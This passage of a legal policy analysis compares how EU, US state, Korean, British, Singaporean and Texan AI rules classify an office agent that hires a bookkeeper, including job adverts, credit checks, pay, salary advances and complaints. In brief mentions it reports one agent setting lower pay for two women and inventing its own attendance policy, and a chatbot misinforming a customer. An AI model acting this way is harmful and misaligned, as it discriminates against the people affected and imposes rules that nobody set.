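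A software company that relies on the clause alone may sincerely believe that it is enough and so never classify the agent as high-risk. If "classified" refers to the company's own assessment, the customer becomes the provider and the company benefits from its mistake. If it refers to the agent's correct status under the Act, the company remains the provider. The second interpretation fits the draft better, because under paragraph 12 the materials as a whole determine the agent's purpose, whatever the company concluded.

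### The duty to cooperate and its exception

A customer that has become the provider needs information from the company that built the agent. Under Article 25(2), that company is no longer the provider of the specific system, but it must cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information, reasonable technical access and other help. The 2024 Act already contained this duty in general terms. In April 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and make breaches punishable, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

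Under the amendments that entered into force in July, the first provider must provide technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing (official text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Breaches now fall under the Act's fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The recitals, where legislators usually give their reasons, do not explain the change.

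The same paragraph exempts the first provider from the duty to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A well-drafted exclusion can therefore keep the software company's agent out of the high-risk category under paragraph 12 of the draft and also end the company's duty to help a customer who makes the agent high-risk. That customer then has all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it would need to fulfil them, so in practice it cannot lawfully recruit with the agent.

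This outcome is defensible if customers respect the exclusion, because the agent then stays out of recruitment. It is a poor outcome if they don't, because the duties fall on the company least able to meet them and the software company does not have to look for breaches. The Council's 2022 text would have required the software company to act once it learned of misuse. The 2026 amendments made cooperation more valuable to customers and more expensive for first providers, so providers now have more reason to rely on the exception.

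The wording of the exception is also clumsy. Read literally, it switches off all of paragraph 2 when the first provider has excluded high-risk uses, including the sentence that releases that provider from its role. A software company that took care to exclude those uses would then remain a provider alongside its customer, while a company that did not would be released. But the exception mentions only cooperation and the handing over of documents, so legislators very probably meant to lift only that duty.

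Article 25(4) may give the customer some help. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool or component used in it must agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. Since July 2026 this paragraph has named AI models, and it has no exception for suppliers that ruled out high-risk uses. It also covers general-purpose models under free and open-source licences, although other free and open-source components are exempt. The company that trained the model inside the agent could therefore have to make such an agreement with the customer. It is less certain that the software company would have to, because it supplied the whole system and not a part of it, and because covering such companies would make much of the exception in Article 25(2) pointless. The Commission could settle this in its guidelines on Article 25.

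### Do users alone define the purpose?

A simpler rule would be that a general agent has no purpose until a user gives it one. The software company would then have no high-risk duties however it marketed the agent, and each customer would be responsible for its own use. The Slovenian text of 2021 would have produced nearly this result. The rule makes some sense, because the owner who asks for a bookkeeper knows about the hiring and the software company does not.

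Under the Act, the provider specifies an AI system's intended purpose, so that purpose does not depend on a customer's later instruction. In paragraph 77 of the draft, the European Commission treats the phrase "intended to be used" in Annex III as another name for the intended purpose. Legislators took the same view of the provider's role in July 2026, when they described the intended purpose as "determined by the provider" in a recital on AI safety components. Providers also could not classify a system before release if its purpose arose only with the first customer's instruction. This does not settle whether an assessment before release can work for an agent that chooses its own steps.

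Users can affect the classification only through Article 25. A customer who uses the agent for a listed purpose can become its provider, but only if the software company had not already offered the agent for that purpose.

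## One hiring task under EU, US state and Korean law

The invented firm that told a general agent to hire a bookkeeper could be in Stockholm, Denver, Los Angeles or Seoul, each of which is covered by an AI law with a list that includes hiring. South Korea's law is already in force, Colorado's and California's bind employers from 1 January 2027, and the EU's high-risk duties follow in December 2027. All four lists cover the core of recruitment, but they differ on the job advert, the salary advance and the contract, and three of them leave out the legal complaint at the end of the task.

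The classification below assumes that the agent does all eight steps, that the owner checks none of them, and that the software company markets the agent for any office work. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, that marketing would make the whole agent high-risk, so for the EU it is more useful to identify which steps match a listed use by themselves.

### Colorado's replacement law

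Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 and then repealed it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* still gave 1 January as the starting date.

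The new law requires less of companies. It drops the old requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments, along with the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination by algorithms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains. The remaining rules mostly provide notices, explanations and rights for the people affected.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists seven "covered domains": education, employment, buying or renting a home, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It omits legal services, which the 2024 law included. A consequential decision is a decision or action about a person that relates to access to, eligibility for or selection for one of these domains, or to compensation. Different prices or terms also count if they are reasonably likely to seriously restrict someone's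 access.

Technology must "materially influence" the decision before duties apply, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical uses do not count. The law also excludes advertising, routine scheduling, fraud prevention and narrow procedural tasks that involve no inference about a person.

It is not yet clear how small a factor must be to count as trivial. The attorney general may clarify this through rules. The first draft, in August 2026, offered both a low and a high threshold (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). An interim draft followed on 6 October with a presumption about when technology materially influences a decision. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the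 attorney general to narrow this presumption to the wording of the statute. The exact threshold hardly matters for the bookkeeper task, because the agent alone makes the decision.

### The lists in California and South Korea

California regulates automated decisions through its consumer privacy law. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. A "significant decision" is one that results in someone getting or not getting financial or lending services, housing, education, health care, or work (including independent contracting) and pay. The definition excludes advertising to consumers and does not mention insurance,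 public benefits or legal services.

California's privacy law covers only companies that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million, handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households in certain ways, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. An ordinary firm of 12 people would therefore have no duties under these rules, so the California column of the table assumes a bigger employer. Colorado's law has no minimum size for employers.

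South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Its heavier duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and that companies use in one of ten areas. Nine of these are energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, transport, decisions about public services, and the assessment of school pupils. The other, in Article 2(4)(g), covers any judgement or evaluation that seriously affects a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring or loan screening. Because hiring and loans are only examples, this entry is closer to a general standard than anything in Annex III. The definition of high-impact AI does not mention agents.

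### The eight steps

Four entries in Annex III matter for this task. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, and 4(b) covers managing people at work. Point 5(b) covers evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit scores, and 8(a) covers the administration of justice.

| Step | EU: Annex III | Colorado: section 6-1-1701 | California: section 7001(ddd) | South Korea: Article 2(4)(g) |
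|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Targets the job advert | Covered if the agent selects people by their characteristics: 4(a) | Not covered: (3)(b)(II) excludes advertising | Not covered: advertising excluded | Unclear |
| 2. Ranks 140 applications | Covered: 4(a) | Covered: (6)(b), employment | Covered: employment | Covered: hiring |
| 3. Interviews applicants and draws up a shortlist | Covered: 4(a) | Covered: (6)(b) | Covered: employment | Covered: hiring |
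| 4. Checks the finalist's credit history | Covered: 4(a), but probably not 5(b) | Covered as part of the hiring decision: (6)(b) | Covered as part of the hiring decision: employment | Covered as part of hiring |
| 5. Sets the pay and makes the offer | Covered: 4(a) or 4(b) | Covered: (3)(a)(I) and (6)(b), compensation | Covered: compensation | Probably covered: hiring |
| 6. Decides on a €2,000 salary advance | Unclear: 5(b) or 4(b) | Unclear: (6)(d), lending, or (6)(b), employment | Probably covered: lending | Unclear: loan screening |
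| 7. Drafts and signs the contract | Unclear: 4(b) if the agent chooses the terms, but not 8(a) | Not covered, unless the agent sets worse terms that restrict access to the job: (3)(a)(II) | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| 8. Answers and settles the complaint | Not covered: outside 8(a) | Not covered: (6) has no legal services | Not covered: no legal services | Unclear |

### Finding the bookkeeper

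The European Commission counts targeted job adverts as recruitment because the targeting determines who learns about the job. If the agent chooses its audience by age, education or browsing habits, it is profiling people and cannot use the filter. The entry does not cover an advert that every visitor to an accountancy website can see, or one targeted only by something the job genuinely requires, such as a professional licence. Because the agent chooses how to advertise, a provider cannot tell beforehand whether this step will fall under the list.

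The job site may also have a system on the high-risk list. The Commission gives the example of a system that uses an advertiser's criteria, such as age and professional background, to work out which social media users should see the vacancy. If the agent sends its criteria to a site with such a system, a single advert involves two high-risk systems from two providers.

In Colorado and California, an employer's agent could show the advert only to men under 40 without triggering either AI law, since both exclude advertising. Discrimination law would still apply. The owner gave the agent a job title and a budget, so the agent had to work out the qualifications in the advert itself. Under the draft guidelines, a tool passes the filter if it puts a recruiter's own requirements into words, but not if it generates the requirements itself.

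All four laws cover the ranking. Colorado's statute names ranking as a way of influencing a decision. In the EU it is enough that a ranking or score appreciably influences the choice. The same goes for interviews, and one of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system scores applicants' spoken or written answers. An agent that also inferred emotions from applicants' voices could come under the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

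Recruitment also involves small tasks such as sending acknowledgements and arranging interview times. Colorado's law excludes routine scheduling. In the EU, a separate scheduling tool is not high-risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, even if it also records requests for a sign language interpreter.

The answers would change if the firm wanted a freelance bookkeeper. Annex III covers the selection of self-employed people and California covers independent contracting, but Colorado's employment domain covers only jobs that create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. Andon Labs' agent in San Francisco chose a painter for the shop front, and Colorado's employment entry would probably not cover that choice. The EU entry would apply if the agent assessed the painter as a person. If the agent only compared offers for the work, the Commission would treat that as choosing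 a tender.

### An employer's credit check

Point 5(b), on credit scoring, probably does not apply to checking the finalist's credit history. The European Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or repay credit. It treats a credit score as high-risk when its purpose is to decide on access to money or to essential services such as housing, electricity or a phone contract. An employer who checks whether a bookkeeper can be trusted with the firm's accounts is assessing reliability at work and is not lending anything.

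The Commission's draft guidelines give an example of a background check that is high-risk under point 4(a). The system combines employment records, social media and, where the law allows it, credit data, then gives the recruiter a risk category or an alert about debts. The filter is unavailable because the system profiles applicants. An agent that reads a credit report and decides whether the finalist is a risk does much the same. A tool that only confirms a professional licence with the official register passes the filter, because its answer is either "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

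If the credit agency that supplied the report uses AI to produce scores that lenders rely on, its system is also listed, under 5(b), however this employer uses the result. The provider of the agency's system and the provider of the agent then each have duties for their own product.

Under Colorado's law the check is part of the decision on whom to hire. The statute excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", and the firm might argue that the check qualifies because a bookkeeper handles money. But the statute's examples are identity checks, monitoring and controls that other laws require. Turning down a finalist because of old debts is still a hiring decision, and the exclusion would be very broad if it covered every check on an employee's honesty.

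### Pay and the contract

Two entries in Annex III overlap when the agent sets the bookkeeper's pay, and the system is high-risk under either. The Commission treats recruitment as lasting until the parties conclude a contract, which puts the offer under 4(a). But pay is also a term of the working relationship, and decisions about such terms fall under 4(b), although that entry mainly covers what happens after selection.

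Colorado's definition of a consequential decision expressly includes pay, so the firm has to notify applicants that it uses the technology. Applicants have a right to an explanation and a human review only after an "adverse outcome", which means a denial, a serious reduction, or terms that are much worse than those of similar people and likely to restrict access to the job. Andon Labs' agent set lower pay for two women. That would have been a consequential decision in Colorado, but the women might not have had a right to an explanation under the AI law, since they got the jobs. Equal pay law would be a better basis for a claim.

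Drafting the contract is outside the EU's justice entry, which covers courts and bodies that resolve disputes, but it may come under the employment entry. In the Commission's reading, the terms of a working relationship include working hours, leave and rest periods. The owner chose only the budget, so the agent had to decide the hours and leave, which looks much more like making decisions about terms. If the owner had chosen all the terms and the agent had only filled in a template, the drafting would resemble the procedural tasks that pass the filter.

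Colorado excludes tools that someone uses only to draft text for human review. The agent also signs the contract, so the firm cannot use this exclusion. For Colorado's law to apply, though, the contract must still involve a consequential decision. It would do so if the agent gave this bookkeeper worse terms than it gave comparable people, such as night shifts at short notice, and those terms effectively denied the bookkeeper the job. A standard contract only records a decision that the agent has already made. California's definition probably does not cover the drafting, since the contract alone does not give or refuse anyone a job.

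### The salary advance

The €2,000 advance is the hardest step to classify. The draft guidelines do not mention salary advances, and its classification depends on how the agent makes its decision.

If the agent checks the bookkeeper's debts and income to see whether the firm will get its money back, it is assessing the bookkeeper's ability to repay. The European Commission writes that such assessments can take place outside the financial sector, and it counts offering loans and credit as an essential service. Point 5(b) would then probably apply, and the credit report from step 4 would become evidence for a lending decision as well as a hiring decision.

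If the agent only applies a house rule, such as no advance above half a month's pay, it does not evaluate the bookkeeper, so point 5(b) would not apply. Point 4(b) might apply, because the Commission counts refusing a leave request as a decision about the terms of work, and refusing an advance to which an employee has a legal right is comparable. Refusing an advance that the firm is free to refuse is closer to the everyday management decisions that the Commission leaves out. If the agent considers the bookkeeper's punctuality, it is evaluating behaviour at work, which point 4(b) covers separately.

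The reason for the request could also matter. The Commission does not regard special loans for leisure or travel as essential services, so an advance for a holiday might be treated differently from one for rent. But the provider has to show that its system is intended only for non-essential services, and a provider of general office software could hardly show this.

California's rules define lending as extending credit or making a loan, which fits an advance fairly well. Colorado does not define "financial or lending service", so a court could treat the advance as lending, as part of the bookkeeper's compensation, or as a routine payroll matter that the law does not cover. In South Korea, deciding on the advance resembles loan screening, although €2,000 may be too little to seriously affect someone's rights.

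### The complaint

The last step is the most obviously legal one, but the EU list does not cover it. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps a judicial authority or an alternative dispute resolution body research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Commission states that the entry excludes systems for the parties and their lawyers, and the firm is a party to the dispute. The firm also cannot be a dispute resolution body, because such a body must be impartial and a settlement is a voluntary agreement between the two sides.

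The applicant could instead take the complaint to an arbitrator or a labour conciliation service. If that body used AI to analyse the case and its decision was binding on at least one side, its system would be high-risk. Whether AI analysis of the same legal question is on the high-risk list can therefore depend on who uses it.

Colorado's removal of legal services from its list probably made no difference here. The entry in the 2024 law covered whether people could get legal services and on what terms. The rejected applicant was not asking the firm for legal help, so it would not have applied. The removal would matter for a law firm whose agent decided which clients to accept.

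Even so, the agent may not be able to deal with the complaint alone. A rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for "meaningful human review" of the decision, and the employer must offer it to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the result, look at the original evidence, and not simply defer to the software. If the complaint asks for this review, an automatic reply with a cash offer would not satisfy the law. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation when an employer uses a listed high-risk system as the basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects.

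South Korea may be the exception. Article 2(4)(g) covers evaluations that seriously affect a person's rights, and a settlement changes what the applicant can claim. But the applicant has to agree to the settlement, so it isn't clear that the agent's evaluation is what affects those rights. The wording of the entry allows either reading.

### When a person takes part

The laws differ more when the owner does some of the work. California's rules apply only if technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* explains that "substantially" replacing it means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. According to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, human involvement requires a reviewer who can interpret the output, considers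 it with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Just clicking "approve" on the agent's recommendation would therefore not count as human involvement.

Suppose the agent reduces the 140 applications to five, and the owner then reads those five files, meets the applicants and picks one. California's rules do not apply to the five finalists, because the owner made the final choice. Nobody looked at the other 135 applications, so the natural reading is that the agent rejected those applicants without human involvement and the rules apply to them. Colorado's law covers all 140 decisions, because the agent's ranking determined which applicants reached the owner. In the EU, the owner's involvement does not affect whether the rules apply.

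South Korea may be closer to California on this point. The science ministry, which administers the Act, has indicated that a person's involvement in the final decision weighs against treating a system as high-impact. If that view prevails, a Korean employer's decision to read the finalists' files could affect whether the software company has duties.

A firm that adds a careful human reviewer avoids California's automated decision rules, but it meets only part of its obligations in the EU and Colorado.

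### One label or many decisions

The Act classifies the system before sale, not its individual steps, so the EU column in the table shows only which steps match the list. An agent that is high-risk because its provider offers it for recruitment remains high-risk while it drafts the contract, answers the complaint or orders office chairs.

An agent has no classification under Colorado or California law until a decision about a person is due. The same agent can fall under Colorado's law when it ranks applicants and outside it when it settles the complaint later that day. The software company does not have to predict every use, but the employer has to notice each time the agent reaches a decision the law covers.

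South Korean law falls between the EU and US state approaches. It applies to systems, and companies have to check in advance whether theirs is high-impact and can ask the ministry to confirm. But the test depends on the area in which the system is used, and the law lacks the EU's detailed rules on a provider's stated purpose.

Although the EU gives the office agent a single label, the high-risk requirements may apply to only part of its work. In its passage on credit scores, the European Commission writes that when a system also has other purposes, its compliance with the high-risk requirements should be assessed only for the high-risk purpose. If the same holds for the rest of Annex III, the provider would have to test the agent's ranking of applicants for accuracy and bias, but not its replies to legal complaints. The Commission does not explain how to separate the two when the agent uses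 one record for the whole task, and it would help if the final guidelines did.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two approaches in *AI Agents Under EU Law* by sorting agents into nine categories and matching their typical actions to EU rules. A recruitment agent that ranks candidates is high-risk under 4(a), while a finance agent that processes invoices is high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness. They conclude that a provider's basic task is to list all of its agent's external actions, its data, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is sensible for an agent with a fixed job, but the bookkeeper task would fall into at least two of their categories, and the agent's provider could make the list only after the owner had typed the instruction.

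### Gaps, overlaps and duties

No list clearly covers the settlement of the complaint, and a contract on standard terms is probably outside all four. The targeted advert is on the EU's list and possibly South Korea's, but not the others. Most overlaps are in the EU, where pay can fall under both employment entries, and the advance under employment and credit. A second entry has little practical effect, because it does not make a system more high-risk. Overlaps matter more when they involve another company's system, as with the job site and the credit agency.

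The duties fall on different companies. In the EU, most of them fall on the software company as provider, and the firm has only the lighter duties of a deployer.

Colorado puts most of the duties on the employer. The employer must announce its use of the technology beforehand, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, let people correct wrong data, arrange the human review and keep records for three years. The software company must supply documentation on intended uses, training data and limitations only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the agent for consequential decisions. The Colorado General Assembly did not say whether "any office task" includes hiring, and the law has no equivalent of the Commission's paragraph 12 to settle this.

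A Colorado employer's duties stay much the same if the software company's terms forbid using the product for hiring. The statute excludes some technology that communicates in natural language if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids them. This exclusion seems written for chatbots, which answer questions and generate text. An agent that makes job offers does more, and an employer who told it to hire someone clearly intended a consequential decision. In the EU, by contrast, a properly worded ban could make the employer the provider.

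In Colorado, the employer has to give people details about the technology and the data it used only to the extent that the software company supplied them. When an applicant sues for discrimination, courts divide the fault between the two companies, and the software company is liable only if the employer used the agent in a way the software company had intended, marketed or agreed to.

In California the duties fall on the business that makes the decision. It must notify people before using the technology and explain on request how it did so. People can often opt out, but an employer can refuse if it uses the technology only to judge whether applicants can do the job and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

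South Korea's law is nearly the opposite of Colorado's because it places duties on companies that develop AI or offer products and services with it. A firm that subscribes to an office agent for its own use appears to be a "user" under the Act, with rights to information but no duties to the people it evaluates. The software company would have to manage risks, provide for human supervision and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. A rejected applicant, an "affected person" under the Act, can seek an explanation of the main criteria, but the employer may have no duty to give one, even though it is the only company the applicant has dealt with.

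## The case for principles that apply in every domain

A risk list can impose strict duties on a firm when its agent ranks job applicants but none when the same agent settles a complaint from one of them. Supporters of a principle-based trigger would apply one general standard to everything the agent does, including recruitment, lending and legal work.

A principle that applies in every domain removes the gaps between entries on a risk list. If the legal test is how seriously a decision affects the person, nobody has to settle whether a salary advance counts as lending or pay. Refusing €2,000 to a bookkeeper who is about to miss the rent may well be serious, while refusing it to one who wants a weekend away probably isn't. Nobody has to predict how agents will be used either, because the test applies when the agent acts and the facts of the case are available.

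Much of the necessary law already exists, and it rarely depends on whether a person or a program did the work. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination in the arrangements an employer makes for deciding whom to hire. This covers targeted job adverts, which Colorado and California leave out of their AI rules. In the United States, a 1970 federal law requires employers to give applicants a copy of their credit report before rejecting them because of it. The ordinary law on misleading statements applies to software too. When Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

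According to the law firm Steptoe, the EU has no dedicated regime for agents, but data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection, product liability and financial rules can all apply to one, alongside the AI Act. Most of these laws don't cover how to supervise an agent that performs eight regulated steps in an afternoon. The EU, Britain, Singapore and Texas have each adopted general standards for automated systems, with very different consequences for a firm that uses such an agent.

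### Article 22 and serious effects on a person

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person bring in a human, give their own view and contest the decision.

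The contract exception is narrow. In guidelines adopted in 2018, EU data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have to sift them automatically. The bookkeeper's firm had 140 applications, which the owner could read in a day or two, so it could hardly claim that automation was necessary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that the exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision.

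A general standard can also cover a company earlier in the process. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score that lenders relied on heavily. The agency that supplied the bookkeeper's credit report could be in the same position if the agent relied heavily on a score. But Article 22 had applied for more than five years before the Court ruled, and throughout that time lawyers disagreed about whether it covered such scoring, which a list could have specified in one line.

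### Britain's regulators and their different powers

Britain kept the EU's data protection law after Brexit but later loosened its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK version. Erskine-Fox (2026) describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that depends on safeguards. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

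The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces this law. According to its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the rules on automated decision-making apply when a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. Significance depends on context. The draft lists areas to consider, such as money, work, health and housing, but it also includes a person's reputation, behaviour and choices. For example, the ICO thinks a children's game that profiles its players to keep them playing longer is likely to have a significant effect, although Annex III has no entry for games.

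A system that only applies a simple rule chosen by a human does not make a decision, as the ICO uses the term. This would probably exempt an agent that refuses any salary advance above half a month's pay because the owner told it to. It would not exempt an agent that made up the rule itself, as Andon Labs' agent did with its attendance policy.

Britain's cross-sector approach to AI extends beyond data protection. In March 2023 a government white paper set out five principles for AI in every sector: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. The white paper gave the principles no legal force and created no AI regulator, leaving existing regulators to apply them with the powers they already had.

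The main British regulator paper on agents is a January 2026 report from the ICO. In it, the ICO confirms that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents, and warns that agents will bring more automated decisions. It also identifies a risk that firms, to leave room for open-ended tasks, will state the purposes of an agent's data processing too broadly. The report is explicitly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the French and Spanish data protection authorities have also published papers on agents.

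The warning about purposes qualifies the argument that principles make prediction unnecessary. Data protection law requires a firm to specify why it collects personal data and limits its use of the data for other purposes. The bookkeeper's firm obtained a credit report in order to hire. If the agent consults the report again when it considers the salary advance, the firm is using it for a new purpose and has to justify that. This principle has an advantage over the lists, which contain no rule about carrying information from one step to another. It also requires somebody to state purposes in advance, though here that is the firm instructing the agent rather than the distant software company.

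A harder problem for Britain is that its regulators have unequal powers. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, can investigate an employer but cannot fine it. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises consumer lending, and no regulator supervises ordinary contracts between a firm and its bookkeeper. The same fairness principle therefore has different consequences at different steps of one task. The ICO is working on agents with the financial, competition and communications regulators through a joint forum. The forum can align their advice but not their powers, and the equality commission is not a member. The EU also divides supervision, between the AI Office and national authorities, but the duties and maximum fines are the same whichever one is in charge.

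### Singapore's graded measures

Singapore's government has written the most detailed standard for agents so far. Its technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the standard in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) notes that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

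IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks a firm to judge each use of an agent by how bad an error would be and how likely it is. Errors are worse if the agent can see sensitive data, change records as well as read them, contact outside systems, or do things that are hard to undo, such as entering into a contract. They are more likely if the agent plans its own steps, if the task is complex, or if an outside company supplies the agent and the firm cannot see how it works. The owner's instruction to hire a bookkeeper and get everything signed raises nearly all of these concerns.

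Limits on an agent should tighten as the risk increases. Dayos, a software company in Singapore, scored each type of request to its IT help desk by how severe a mistake would be, whether the company could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now go to an agent that works alone, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

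The bookkeeper's steps rank differently under these factors than under the lists. Signing the contract and paying a settlement are among the most serious steps, because the firm can't easily take them back. Ranking the applications looks harmless by comparison if the owner can still redo it before anyone hears back, but it is serious because it concerns hiring. IMDA's first factor is the domain and its tolerance for errors, with health care and law as examples of high-risk domains. Domain is therefore one consideration among many in the framework, and a firm that applied it would still need some idea of which areas of life matter most.

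IMDA goes further in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can work through chat apps. It tells firms to avoid a single "all-powerful" agent with unrestricted access and to use several agents with narrow roles. Under this advice, the bookkeeper's firm should not let the agent that reads CVs also hold the electronic signature. The framework thus manages general agents partly by narrowing what each one can do, which is sensible but gives up some of the convenience the owner wanted from a general agent.

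### Texas and harmful intent

The Texas Legislature chose a much simpler standard. Its *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It also bans systems intentionally designed to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation* contrasts this law with those of the EU and Colorado because it has no risk categories and does not generally tie its rules to jobs, housing, loans or health care. The discrimination ban still has some industry exceptions. It does not apply to insurers that other laws already cover, and a federally insured bank complies with it by following banking law.

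A test of intent works poorly for agents. The act adds that a "disparate impact", meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent. Suppose an agent ranks women lower because of a pattern in its training data. The prohibition applies only to people and companies, and neither the owner, who asked for a bookkeeper, nor the software company, which sold an office tool, intended to discriminate. The law applies in almost every domain, but it does not cover the most likely way for an agent to discriminate. The law firm Fisher Phillips adds in *The next state to regulate AI will be Texas* that state law already prohibited deliberate discrimination.

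General laws can have gaps too. Federal employment law can cover unintended effects, but its main statutes apply only to employers with at least 15 employees, so they do not cover the bookkeeper's firm, which has 12.

Enforcement in Texas can also come late. Only the attorney general can bring a case, although a consumer can complain through the office's website. The attorney general has to notify the company and wait 60 days, and must drop the matter if the company fixes the violation and documents the change. After that, a court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not. A company that finds a violation through its own testing has a defence. This gives firms a reason to test their systems, but an applicant whom the agent rejected unlawfully cannot sue under the act and gets nothing from it.

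### Ranking and settling in Manchester and Singapore

The British and Singaporean approaches lead to quite different work for the owner. If the firm is in Manchester and the agent ranks the 140 applications, the ranking meets all three parts of the ICO test because it evaluates people, it affects their chances of a job, and nobody reviews it.

The owner could avoid the rules by becoming meaningfully involved in every decision, since spot checks are not enough. For each applicant, the owner would have to understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the result and act before the decision takes effect. At five minutes per application, this would take nearly 12 hours. The agent can instead reject people alone if the firm tells them about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance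 regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) adds that a firm must assess the impact on data protection when the risk is high, and should work with the developer to test for bias. A small customer of a general office agent has little influence over its developer. The firm would also have to keep sensitive details, such as a disability mentioned in a CV, from influencing the ranking unless it meets stricter conditions, such as explicit consent.

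The firm could easily get this wrong without noticing. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the finding as employers not realising that they were doing so. The employers had volunteered to take part, so others may well be doing worse. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports uncertainty about the scope of the rules and inconsistent human involvement.

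This is good evidence for the objection that general standards are vague. As Kaplow's analysis would predict, each firm has to work out for itself what a legislature or regulator could have decided once. The ICO's examples reduce the problem, and its list of areas to consider makes the standard more like a rule for hiring and credit. Both help less with unusual decisions, where a general standard is supposed to be most useful.

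Regulators can correct employers' mistakes, but usually after applicants have missed out on the job. The ICO ordered some employers to fix their practices, and 16 companies acted on its recommendations, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026). A firm of 12 people would be more likely to learn of a mistake from a rejected applicant than from a regulator.

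That applicant's complaint is the last step of the task. If it contests the automated ranking, the firm must involve a person, so the agent cannot deal with it alone. If it alleges discrimination, the Equality Act limits how the parties can settle. The agreement normally binds the applicant only if Acas, the public conciliation service, helped to arrange it, or if it is in writing and the applicant had independent advice. If the agent offers £1,000 by email and the applicant accepts, the applicant could still bring the claim, although a tribunal would probably take the payment into account. The owner would learn of the mistake when the tribunal's letter arrived, perhaps months later. None of the lists clearly covers this settlement, but the Equality Act, which does not mention AI, already has a precise rule for it.

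In Singapore the owner would follow IMDA by putting checkpoints into the task before it began. X0PA, a recruitment software company whose work IMDA describes, requires human approval for the shortlist and the final choice. Its agents give reasons for their scores, and it trains recruiters to recognise when an agent has misread an unusual career. The bookkeeper's firm could adopt the same checkpoints for its 140 applications, though a person who approves a shortlist of five may never look at the other 135.

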